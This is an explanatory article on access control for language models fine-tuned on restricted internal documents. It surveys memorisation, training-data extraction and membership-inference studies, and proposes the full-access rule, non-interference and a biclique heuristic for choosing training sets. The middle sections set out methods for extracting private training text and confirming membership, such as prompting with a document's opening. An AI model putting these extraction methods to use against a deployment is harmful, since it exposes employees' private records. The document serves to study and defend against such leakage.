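# Access control for language models trained on restricted documents

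## Why training on restricted documents breaks document permissions

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting the likely next word or word fragment, one at a time. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until its predictions better fit a large body of text. Most models in general use are trained on public material such as websites, books and code. Some organisations also train models on their own internal files, many of which are restricted documents that only some members of the organisation may read.

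Access control, or deciding who may read what, works well for files but does not carry over to a model trained on them, because the model keeps no record of which document shaped which answer. According to *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025), access control structures "can completely break down" once a model trained on separated data answers people with different privileges. One of the paper's examples is a clinic where doctors, nurses, technicians and patients might all query the same model, although each role may read different records.

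### How a file system enforces permission

Windows is a typical case. When a user logs on, the system checks the account name and password and creates an access token, a record that identifies the user and every group the user belongs to. Every process that runs on the user's behalf carries a copy of this token, as Microsoft's *Parts of the Access Control Model* explains. Each document has an access control list (ACL), which names the people or groups allowed to read it. When a program tries to open the document, the system performs what Microsoft calls an access check, comparing the token with the list entry by entry until it can grant or deny access or has no entries left.

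Windows refuses access to anyone the list does not cover. An empty list therefore closes a file to everyone, but according to Microsoft's *DACLs and ACEs*, a file with no list at all is open to everyone. Windows can also keep an audit record of successful attempts to open a file, failed attempts, or both.

The system makes the same comparison for a salary table as for a canteen menu, without needing to understand either. The comparison works because each document is a separate object with its own access list.

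### A company with three buckets

A hypothetical company has 100 staff and 17,000 documents. Everyone may read the 10,000 general documents. Ten personnel staff may also read 2,000 personnel files, and 20 engineers may also read 5,000 files on a development programme, Project X. Three executives, who belong to neither group, may read everything. The other 67 staff may read only the general documents.

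| Staff | Number | General (10,000) | Personnel (2,000) | Project X (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff | 67 | yes | no | no |
| Personnel staff | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Engineers | 20 | yes | no | yes |
| Executives | 3 | yes | yes | yes |

There may be 17,000 access control lists here, but only three different ones. A set of documents with identical read permissions is a bucket, which research papers call a security domain. A person's access policy is the set of buckets that person may read, so an engineer's access policy consists of the general bucket and the Project X bucket. Permissions in real organisations are rarely this simple. In a software firm, every code repository can have its own permissions, so *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) treats each repository as a separate bucket.

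### What training does to the documents

Language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses general text and produces a base model with a broad command of language. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of documents. A company that trains on internal files will normally buy or download a base model and fine-tune it, since pretraining costs far more.

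The mechanism is much the same in both stages. The computer takes a batch of documents, runs the model's predictions against the actual words, and measures the error, which engineers call the loss. For each document it then computes a gradient: a list, as long as the list of parameters, of how the loss on that document would respond to a small change in each one. Finally it shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the average loss. Write θ for the parameters, η for the size of the step and g₁ to gₙ for the gradients of the n documents in the batch. In its simplest form the update is:

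θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Suppose the company shuffles its 17,000 documents and trains the model on them 32 at a time. An average batch will hold about 19 general documents, nine Project X files and four personnel files. The training program adds their 32 gradients together, uses the sum to update the parameters once, and discards the gradients. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the new parameters which part of the update came from a salary file.

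The next batch mixes the documents' effects further, because its gradients depend on the parameters left by the previous batch. Without the personnel files, the engineers' reports would also have produced somewhat different adjustments. One pass through the collection takes a little over 530 batches and produces a single set of parameters, which the model uses to answer every later question, whoever asks it. Any part of the training data can therefore affect any answer, and this is the problem Tiwari and colleagues start from.

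The file system can still protect the model's parameters, because they sit in one or more files that can have an access control list. But that list controls access only to the model as a whole. It can't let an engineer use the model while withholding the contents of the 2,000 personnel files, because the parameters don't store those files as separate items.

### Who may use a model trained on all 17,000 documents?

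The three executives can use the model safely because they could already read everything it was trained on. Everyone else would be using a model trained on documents they are not allowed to read: 2,000 for an engineer, 5,000 for a member of the personnel staff, and 7,000 for each of the other 67. If the company opens the model to all 100 staff, the permissions on those 7,000 files still control who can open them, but no longer control who can learn what is in them. If the company opens it only to the executives, only 3% of the staff can use the tool it paid for.

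Restricted information can leak without anyone attacking the system. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an employee outside the personnel department who has access to a model fine-tuned on pay policies and may extract them "either inadvertently or deliberately". Models can reproduce their training text word for word, but a paraphrase is enough to reveal a pay policy. In the paper's words, a model trained across departments "effectively flattens internal data silos".

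The company could instead train only on the 10,000 general documents. All staff could then use the model, but it would have no information about Project X, which may be the one subject the engineers wanted help with. Tiwari and colleagues describe the same dilemma for a firm that wants a code-writing assistant. If the firm trains the model on every repository, employees may learn about code they have no permission to see, but training only on the shared repositories would produce a worse model.

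### Why organisations want to train on internal documents at all

A model can use a document it was not trained on through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short. When a question arrives, a search program finds the most relevant passages in the document collection and gives them to the model with the question. The model's parameters do not change. *Data Quality over Capacity*, a paper from July 2026, describes retrieval as the default way for a model to use a collection it was not trained on. Retrieval suits a company with restricted files because ordinary permissions can govern the search, so the company needs some further reason to train a model on those files.

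One is vocabulary and house style. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning service trains models on a customer's own documents, and its listed uses include drafting contracts and proposals to company templates and rewriting announcements in the company's voice. Such habits are spread across thousands of documents, and a few retrieved passages convey them poorly. Chandra (2025), announcing the service, argued that an off-the-shelf model with retrieval may miss a business's processes, terminology and style. Microsoft has a product to sell, but some research supports the argument. Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small, early language model, on text from 50 Reddit communities, and the fine-tuned version consistently predicted the text better than the version with general pretraining only. Current base models start with a much wider vocabulary, so the gap is probably smaller today for ordinary prose,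 but they will not have been trained on abbreviations that Project X engineers invented last spring.

The other reason to train on the documents is that some knowledge is spread over many files. The cause of Project X's delay may be clear only from 40 sets of meeting notes read together, and a search program has to find all the pieces before the model can combine them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured a small version of this problem. With a clean index of single sentences, keyword search found the answer to 98% of test questions about isolated facts, which leaves training little to add. For questions that required two separate sentences, retrieval worked 86% of the time, but only 68% when the index also held 200,000 irrelevant entries. A model that had the facts in its parameters and also received one retrieved sentence combined them correctly 96% of the time.

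The best result there came from combining training and retrieval, and other work also suggests that the two complement each other. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a series of models and then let the larger ones look up passages during tests. Looking up text from the model's own training data gave 72–92% of the gain from looking up new text, so a model may be unable to recall a document when needed even if it was trained on it.

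It is also hard to put documents into a model's parameters reliably. *Data Quality over Capacity* cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on new facts can be slow and can lead a model to make things up. Its own experiments took about two months and went from one document to 99, well short of 17,000. The case for training is weak for looking up single facts, but much stronger for style, terminology and questions that span many files.

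### The options, and how to compare them

A company that wants some of these benefits without opening every file to every employee has several options. It can use permission-based retrieval, which leaves restricted documents out of training and, when someone asks a question, gives the model only passages that person may read. It can train separate models, each on documents that all of its users may read, and run them on separate computer systems if necessary. It can keep one base model unchanged, train an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) on each bucket, and attach only the adapters that match the asker's access policy. It can separate the buckets from pretraining onwards, using modules called experts that each learn from one bucket and that the system can switch on or off. Or it can train one shared model on everything and then teach it to withhold what the asker may not know, or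 enforce this with filters.

Each of these gives something up, and the comparison comes down to capability, auditability and leakage risk.

Capability means how useful the answers are to the people who ask. It includes whether someone with access to several buckets gets answers that draw on all of them. For example, an executive who asks how many staff Project X will need should get an answer that uses both the engineers' plans and the personnel files.

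Auditability is the ability to show what shaped an answer. A system's log can show who opened a file, and a company can keep a list of the passages that retrieval gave the model. For knowledge held in the model's parameters, the only option is training data attribution, which covers methods that score each training document for its estimated influence on a given output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that determining which documents had the most influence "remains a fundamental open problem".

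The estimates can be far off. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. On one of their two tasks, a well-known method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one document stated the fact. When 50 documents stated it in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The team partly fixed this by changing how the methods score individual words, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The remaining errors still matter because office files normally repeat information, with the same budget figure appearing in slides, minutes and emails.

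The training document identified as the source of an answer also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods and finds low agreement between those that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as gradients and shared wording. An auditor trying to find the personnel file behind an answer could therefore get different files from two respectable tools.

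Leakage risk is the chance that an answer reveals to a person something from a document outside their access policy. It requires different defences from the risk of information escaping to the outside world. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had deployed a model cut off from the internet so that US intelligence agencies could use it on top-secret material. Such isolation guards against outsiders, but it doesn't stop an analyst from learning secrets that only a colleague in the same building is cleared to see. That problem becomes more pressing if models train on secret material as well as read it, which The Decoder reports the Pentagon is planning. In the example company, the engineer who learns a colleague's salary from the shared model has a valid account and has asked an ordinary question, so a firewall would not block the exchange.

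## How restricted text comes out of a trained model

A shared model can disclose a restricted document without quoting it. Suppose one of the company's 2,000 personnel files belongs to a technician, Daniel Voss, and says: "Following the hearing on 3 March, this letter is your final written warning for repeated absence." An engineer who is not allowed to open the file could learn about it from the model in four ways.

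| Kind of disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Word-for-word repetition | The engineer asks for a sample warning letter, and the model prints the sentence above, date included. |
| Restated fact | The engineer asks who could cover a night shift, and the model advises against Voss because he is on a final warning. |
| General tendency | Most of the warning letters the model drafts concern absence, which suggests that absence is the company's main disciplinary problem. |
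| Confirmation | The engineer has seen what may be a copy of the letter, and a statistical test indicates that the model trained on that text, so the letter is probably real. |

Most of the research is on word-for-word repetition, because a computer can count it by comparing a model's output with its training data. Facts restated in different words are much harder to count, so the extraction rates below mostly leave them out.

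### Why models memorise

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The loss on a document is lowest when the model gives every actual next token a probability of 100%, so a model that could reproduce all of its training data would score best on it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, when many people assumed large models memorised very little because they trained on huge collections and often saw each text only once.

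A model can also complete a sentence correctly without having memorised it, since almost any model would guess "warning" after "final written". Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general skill at prediction. In practice the reference is usually a larger model trained on much more varied text. For a text x, their measure comes to:

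memorised bits = log₂ ( p(x) under the trained model / p(x) under the reference model )

Here p(x) is the probability a model assigns to the whole text, and the result counts as zero if the trained model assigns the text no higher probability than the reference model does. If the reference model assigns the sentence from Voss's letter a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ and the company's model assigns it 2⁻²⁰, the company's model has memorised 70 bits of it.

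In one study, small GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. This was measured using random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. Models trained on more ordinary text than they could store retained less about each text and relied more on general patterns.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. The company's 17,000 documents would take up roughly 0.1 gigabytes if each held a thousand words. The comparison is rough, because the team measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters and pretraining will already have used much of the space. Still, the model probably has enough room to memorise a collection this small.

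### The early extraction studies

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues picked out 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that looked memorised, and over 600 of them were word-for-word training text. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses that appeared in only one training document. They also found a memorised passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, so a model can repeat training text even when nobody is trying to extract it.

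Two years later, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what makes models reproduce training text more often. They gave models from the GPT-Neo family the beginnings of training passages and counted how often the models produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Larger models did so more often, with a tenfold increase in parameters adding 19 percentage points to the rate. The rate also rose with the number of copies of a passage in the training data. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found the same pattern for size and repetition.

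The largest GPT-Neo model also completed more of the passages when given more text, 33% with 50 tokens and 65% with 450. These percentages are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose many heavily repeated passages. The trend is still a concern for the company, since an employee who has the first page of a restricted report is better placed to obtain the second.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) worked on a much larger scale, generating a billion tokens from each of several open models and searching the results automatically. The six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo alone yielded 591,475 different 50-token training passages, about a thousand times the number verified in GPT-2.

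### What current models repeat

Estimates of how much training data models memorise range from 0.1% to 10% of passages, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The estimates vary partly because researchers count memorisation differently. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 newer ones thought to be absent from it. When the test required only ten matching tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. It also completed about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. When the test required 50 matching tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

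Individual documents can differ widely even when the average is below 1%. The same team tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, comparing each with a newer book by the same author. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by this standard, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Much of that memorised text would never appear in practice. If a model has probability p of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Some of the passages that counted as memorised had a p of around 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing such a passage. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that could be recovered exactly fell to 12.3%. This is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about verbatim copies. It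 is less reassuring for one worried about facts, because a fact can be worded in many ways and the calculation counts only one.

For an employer, the more useful figure is how often training text appears in normal use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied OLMo 3 32B and two 7-billion-parameter models in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of input and searched the training data for matches. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

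| Input | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences on subjects close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Unprompted outputs were mostly harmless text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and code. But 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in that data. When the model received the opening of a document, most of the long training passages it reproduced came from other documents. An engineer who pastes in a report they are allowed to read could therefore get back part of another report that they don't have access to.

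Office use probably falls between the second and third rows, because employees tend to mention a document's subject or title without quoting it. Barmina and colleagues did not test such questions, and they tested only base models. The further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant could raise or lower the rates. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also recovered book text from several commercial assistants, although they tried only fourteen books.

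### Fine-tuning on a small collection

The company would fine-tune on only 17,000 documents, probably in several passes, and extraction rates for that kind of training are much higher. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. They used 14,500 general emails and 2,000 with a phone number, some of which they repeated up to five times. They then gave each model the text leading up to a number and checked whether it produced the right digits.

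| Copies in the training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

An extra pass over the data has much the same effect as an extra copy, since the model trains on every document again. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* suggests that fine-tuning accounts for most of what can be extracted, although the base models may already have seen some of the numbers because the Enron emails have been public for years. The 2026 study used LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Extraction from the Enron emails was close to zero before fine-tuning. After five passes, 18% to 35% of the extracted text was correct, depending on the method.

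The type of fine-tuning may also matter. Al Sahili and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only an adapter. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that LoRA memorised far less than full fine-tuning on GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, with almost no copying. The two results are compatible. That study measured similarity between passages, while the Enron test checked whether the model produced one short number when given the exact text that originally preceded it, so a model might pass the similarity test and still reveal a salary.

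### Tendencies learned from many files

Some restricted information can only be learned by combining many files, such as the share of staff on final warnings or the typical pay gap between two departments. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statistics can be recovered from a model. They fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, setting the share of female patients at 30%, 50% or 70%, and then estimated that share from text the models generated.

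When Llama 3 was trained on whole conversations, estimates based on the text it generated were off by about one percentage point. Asking the model directly for the figure gave errors of 4 to 18 points, so a model's writing can reveal a statistic even when its direct answer is wrong. When the model was trained only to produce the doctors' replies, the estimates from generated text were much worse, with average errors of 6 to 24 points, probably because patients' sex shows mainly in their own messages.

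This kind of disclosure is hard to separate from the purpose of training. A company that fine-tunes a model to draft letters in its usual style wants the model to learn what its letters have in common, including the most common reason for a warning.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a text was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to predict their training texts slightly better than similar texts they have not seen. The tester must already have the candidate text, so the test reveals less than extraction does. Confirmation can still be damaging, for example if the text is a leaked redundancy plan that the company has refused to discuss.

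The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and reports a match if the loss is below some cut-off. That works poorly for dull, predictable text, which has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Stronger versions therefore train a set of reference models, some with the text and some without, and calculate:

likelihood ratio = p(observed loss if the text was in the training data) / p(observed loss if it was not)

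A ratio above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data. Researchers usually evaluate a test by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

AUC can overstate how useful a test is for someone who needs to be sure about one document, so researchers also report how many training texts the test identifies at a fixed rate of false alarms. When Al Sahili and colleagues used such tests to check text extracted from an older model, one test had an AUC of 0.88 but confirmed only 41% of the correct extractions when false alarms were held to 5%.

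Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether these tests work on large pretrained models. Several early papers reported an AUC of around 0.8, but they used texts written after the model's training as their examples of text it wasn't trained on. Critics showed that a simple program could tell the old texts from the new by their vocabulary, without using the model. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) drew the training and non-training texts from the same collection, and the tests did little better than guessing. Others objected that this setup made the two groups unusually alike.

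Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, which let them run one of the strongest known tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. The test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal conditions, with a single pass over the data. Ten passes raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797. Their largest model had one billion parameters, so applying these results to today's much larger models requires extrapolation. Morris and colleagues similarly predict, from their work on model capacity, that a loss-based test on a modern pretrained model will do no better than chance on an average text, though unusual texts may still be detectable.

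There is much less disagreement about fine-tuned models. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), they are far more exposed because fine-tuning uses smaller datasets and often repeats them. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) reached average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 on two fine-tuned models by comparing each with its version before fine-tuning, but only 0.61 and 0.64 without that comparison. Fine-tuning a freely downloadable base model therefore makes the test easier, since anyone can obtain the earlier version. Most of these tests need probabilities that an employee with only a chat window would not normally see. The company's own auditors would see them, and can use the tests to look for leaks, such as from an adapter.

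Membership inference can succeed even when the extraction rate is low. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. Even the easiest of those to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Why cleaning and filtering are not enough

Companies can try to reduce leakage by removing duplicates from the training data, stripping out names, or scanning the model's answers before anyone sees them. These measures work best on information with a recognisable form, such as a phone number or a paragraph pasted into several files, but much of what a company restricts has no such form. Suppose Project X will close a factory next year. A budget has no entry for the factory after June, meeting minutes mention the end of a lease, and a staffing plan moves the factory's engineers elsewhere. These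 documents share no sentence for a duplicate search to find, and none of them needs to contain a personal name.

Even with names removed from the personnel files, colleagues will recognise "the night-shift technician at the northern depot" as Voss. Removing enough detail to hide him would also make the model less useful to the personnel staff, who are allowed to know.

A scanner that checks answers can detect something shaped like a salary, but as Bhatt and colleagues point out, it cannot determine whether the answer came from training documents that this user may not read. For example, a Project X engineer may be allowed to read that "the factory closes in June" when a member of the personnel staff is not. Blocking the sentence for everyone would deprive the engineers of information they are entitled to, and the scanner cannot make an exception for them because it has no record of the answer's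 sources. Training a model to refuse certain questions, or using differential privacy to limit the influence of any single record, also leaves gaps when a fact is spread over thousands of records.

The evidence suggests that these measures lower the rate of leakage. In the Enron experiment, numbers that appeared once leaked about half as often as numbers that appeared five times, but a third or more of the numbers that appeared once still leaked. Morris and colleagues got a better result by removing every duplicate from their text. Once the dataset was large enough, their models completed training passages no more often than passages that weren't in the training data. But that took a dataset far larger than the model's capacity, and the company's dataset is far smaller than its model's.

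Further training can also make a model reveal less about general tendencies in its training data. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained fine-tuned models to move their output towards a chosen ratio, such as an equal number of men and women, which made the true ratio in the data harder to infer. The company would have to decide in advance which statistics to disguise.

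A lower rate may be acceptable for some material, such as old project reports that are restricted mostly out of habit. It is harder to accept for personnel files, because staff ask the model so many questions. If each of the company's 97 staff who aren't allowed to read everything asks ten questions a day, and cleaning and filtering reduce disclosures to one answer in 10,000, someone will still receive restricted information about once every ten days.

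## The rule for who may use a model trained on restricted documents

Cleaning and filtering only make leaks rarer, so a company that wants to prevent them has to control who uses the model. In a September 2025 paper, Bhatt and colleagues propose the full-access rule, which lets a person use a model fine-tuned on restricted documents only if that person is allowed to read all of them.

In the example company, a model fine-tuned on the general documents and the personnel files would be open to 13 people, the ten personnel staff and the three executives. A model fine-tuned on the general documents and Project X would be open to 23 people. The rule also determines which documents a model can train on, given its intended users. A model meant for both the engineers and the personnel staff can train only on the 10,000 general documents, because those are the only files both groups can access.

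The rule doesn't depend on how much the model memorises or how well it refuses questions. If everyone who can question the model could already open Daniel Voss's warning letter, it doesn't matter whether the model quotes the letter, paraphrases it or merely reflects it. The rule assumes that the base model contains nothing restricted, and the paper applies it only to models pretrained on public material.

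The rule also covers everyone who will see the answer. When an engineer and a member of the personnel staff write a report together, they may not use the Project X model, because one of them is not allowed to read its training files. The system should then switch to a model that both may use. If there isn't one, as is usual when one of the writers works for another organisation, it should use a general public model.

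### Older rules for secret information

The US military faced a similar problem around 1970, when people with different clearances began to share computers. The best-known answer is the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. Every document has a level, such as confidential or secret, and every person has a clearance. Nobody may read anything above their clearance, and a program that has read secret material may not write to a file at a lower level. Without the second rule, a faulty or malicious program run by an officer cleared to read a secret report could copy the report into a file open to everyone.

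Documents can also belong to categories, such as a particular weapons project, and a reader needs clearance for each of a document's categories. Anything a program writes after reading two documents must therefore carry the higher of their levels and the categories of both. If training counts as reading and answering counts as writing, a model trained on personnel files and Project X carries both categories, and only someone cleared for both may see its answers. The full-access rule follows from this. However, an official can declassify a report after reading it through, but nobody can check a model's parameters that way.

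Controlling reading and writing isn't enough, because information can travel by other routes. If a secret program fills a shared disk, an uncleared user can notice, and two cooperating programs could use the disk to send a message. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) addresses this by defining security in terms of what users can see. It introduces a property called non-interference, which holds between two groups of users if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

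### Non-interference for a language model

Tiwari and colleagues adapted the definition to machine learning, with training documents in place of other users' actions. Let D be a collection divided into buckets d₁ to dₘ, and let D′ be another version of the same collection, with buckets d′₁ to d′ₘ. Let a be a person's access policy, and x a question. Write M(D, a, x) for the probabilities of all the possible answers that a system trained on D could give that person. The system satisfies non-interference for access policy a if, for every D, D′ and x:

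if dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every bucket j in a, then M(D, a, x) = M(D′, a, x)

Under this definition, changing documents that a person may not read never changes the answers that person gets. Suppose the company trained the system twice, once on the real personnel files and once on a set in which Voss's letter is a commendation. Both versions would have to give the same answers to an engineer's questions, with the same probabilities. The definition compares probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently.

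The definition also covers the point at which an answer stops, so the answer's length must not depend on restricted files. Refusals can break the rule too. Suppose the company trains a model to decline questions about anyone with a disciplinary record. If the model declines the engineer's questions about Voss but answers questions about the technician on the next shift, the engineer learns that Voss has a disciplinary record.

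Non-interference is stricter than the full-access rule because it applies to everything that shapes an answer, including the software that chooses which model to use. It is also more flexible because, instead of barring some people from a model, it could let all 100 staff use one system, provided each answer drew only on buckets the asker may access. Tiwari and colleagues built such a system, with a separate module for each bucket.

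Testing cannot establish non-interference, because a tester would have to try every possible set of personnel files and every possible question. The company has to show from the system's design that the restricted files cannot affect the answer. Under the full-access rule, most of that work is comparing the list of documents used in training with the list of people who may use the model.

### Permissions as a graph

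The rule determines whether a given model is safe for a given person, but not which documents to train on. To choose the documents, Bhatt and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, readers on the other, and a link between each reader and every document that reader may open. The example company's graph has 1,141,000 links: 100 for each of the 10,000 general documents, 13 for each of the 2,000 personnel files and 23 for each of the 5,000 Project X files.

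A biclique is a set of readers and a set of documents in which every reader has a link to every document. The 20 engineers and the 5,000 Project X files form a biclique, but the engineers and the personnel files do not. Adding even one member of the personnel staff to the engineers would also break the Project X biclique. The company can safely train a model on the documents in any biclique and open it to the readers in that biclique, because the definition of a biclique includes the full-access rule.

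If an administrator decides in advance who should have the model, choosing the training documents is easy. The program goes through the documents once and keeps each one whose access list includes all the chosen people. For the 20 engineers, it keeps 15,000 documents.

Without such a decision, the program needs a way to rank the bicliques. The paper scores each biclique by its number of links, which is the number of readers multiplied by the number of documents. A high score requires a reasonable number of both. A model scores badly if everyone may use it but it was trained on only three memos, or if it was trained on the whole archive but only one person may use it.

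### Why the best choice is hard to find

René Peeters proved in 2003 that deciding whether a graph contains a biclique with at least a given number of links is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed biclique, but no known method quickly finds the biclique with the most links in every large graph. A fast method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design.

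The problem is hard because there are so many possible groups of readers. Given a group, the program can find all the documents its members share in one pass. But 100 people can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different groups, and each additional person doubles the number. Exact search methods can rule out many groups at once, yet they are still slow on graphs with many links, which Bhatt and colleagues describe as common in large organisations.

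The example company has only three different access lists, so few of those groups matter and anyone could compare the options by hand. But large organisations may have thousands of lists that overlap in irregular ways.

### The heuristic, step by step

The paper therefore uses a heuristic, a quick method that usually finds a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. The administrator can first set a minimum number of readers and a minimum number of documents. The program then works as follows:

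1. It collects the different access lists in use. The example company has three.
2. It takes one list and finds every document that everyone on the list may read. Starting from the Project X list, it finds the 5,000 Project X files and the 10,000 general documents.
3. It finds everyone who may read all of those documents. Here it finds the same 23 people it started with.
4. It discards the result if it has too few readers or too few documents, and otherwise keeps it as a candidate.
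5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for every list, it returns the candidate with the most links.

The third step never adds people when the program starts from a document's own access list, because that document is always in the set and nobody outside its list may read it. The step would be useful for a group chosen by hand. If the program started from the 20 engineers, for example, the step would add the three executives, who may read everything the engineers can.

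Every candidate's readers therefore match an existing access list exactly, which makes the heuristic fast but means it can miss the best answer. It makes roughly as many comparisons as the number of different lists multiplied by the number of documents, or 51,000 for the example company. Bhatt and colleagues argue that a few groups of readers usually account for most of an organisation's files, so the best group is likely to have its own list. If it does, the heuristic is certain to find the largest biclique.

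The heuristic fails when the best group of readers exists only as an overlap between lists. Suppose a firm's only files are 1,000 finance documents and 1,000 legal documents, each set has 50 permitted readers, and 45 people are on both lists. The heuristic considers two models with 50,000 links each. A model for the 45 people who may read all 2,000 documents would have 90,000 links, but the heuristic never considers it because no document's list consists of exactly those 45 names.

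### Which model should the company train?

The example company has three candidates, plus one that the heuristic overlooks.

| Model | Readers | Documents | Links | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 59% |
| Personnel | 13 | 12,000 | 156,000 | 71% |
| Project X | 23 | 15,000 | 345,000 | 88% |
| Executives (never considered) | 3 | 17,000 | 51,000 | 100% |

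With no minimum sizes, the heuristic chooses the general model by a wide margin. This is the only model in the table trained on no restricted documents, so the company is left with a model that has no information about Project X. If the administrator requires at least 12,000 documents, the general model no longer qualifies and the heuristic chooses the Project X model. That model covers 88% of the documents, but 77 of the 100 staff can't use it.

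The executives' model has the same problem as the overlap between finance and legal. The three executives are on both restricted lists, but no document's list contains only their names, so the heuristic omits their model. This makes little difference here, because their model, with 51,000 links, would not have been chosen. But if the company required 16,000 documents, the heuristic would find no suitable model, even though the executives' model meets that requirement.

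Bhatt and colleagues describe a trade-off between entity coverage, the share of people who may use the model, and document coverage, the share of documents used to train it. Adding documents can only shrink the group of permitted users or leave it unchanged. Multiplying the two shares is a convenient way to balance them, but it treats 10,000 canteen menus and travel forms as twice as valuable as 5,000 engineering reports. The administrator's minimum sizes may therefore affect the choice more than the search does.

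The result also depends on whether each reader is a single person or a whole group, since the paper allows both. If the company's lists name four groups of staff instead of 100 individuals, the general model scores 40,000 and the Project X model 30,000, which is much closer than when the program counts people. With 11,000 Project X files instead of 5,000, the Project X model would score higher than the general model if the program counts groups, but lower if it counts people. The paper suggests giving important users or documents extra weight as a future improvement, and weighting each group by its size would remove this difference between counting groups and counting people.

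Even the choice of model can reveal information about restricted documents. Suppose Project X had only 1,500 files and the minimum stayed at 12,000 documents. The Project X model would have only 11,500 documents, so the heuristic would select the personnel model. A member of the personnel staff who knew the minimum could infer from that model's existence that Project X has fewer than 2,000 files. The model satisfies the full-access rule, but the way it was selected violates non-interference. Few companies would worry about a leak this small, and an administrator can avoid it by choosing the readers first.

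### Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning

Bhatt and colleagues write that an initial version of this method is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, a commercial service for training models on a customer's own documents. Microsoft's project page, *FineACL*, confirms this. Microsoft (2025) announced the service in May 2025 and scheduled early access for June.

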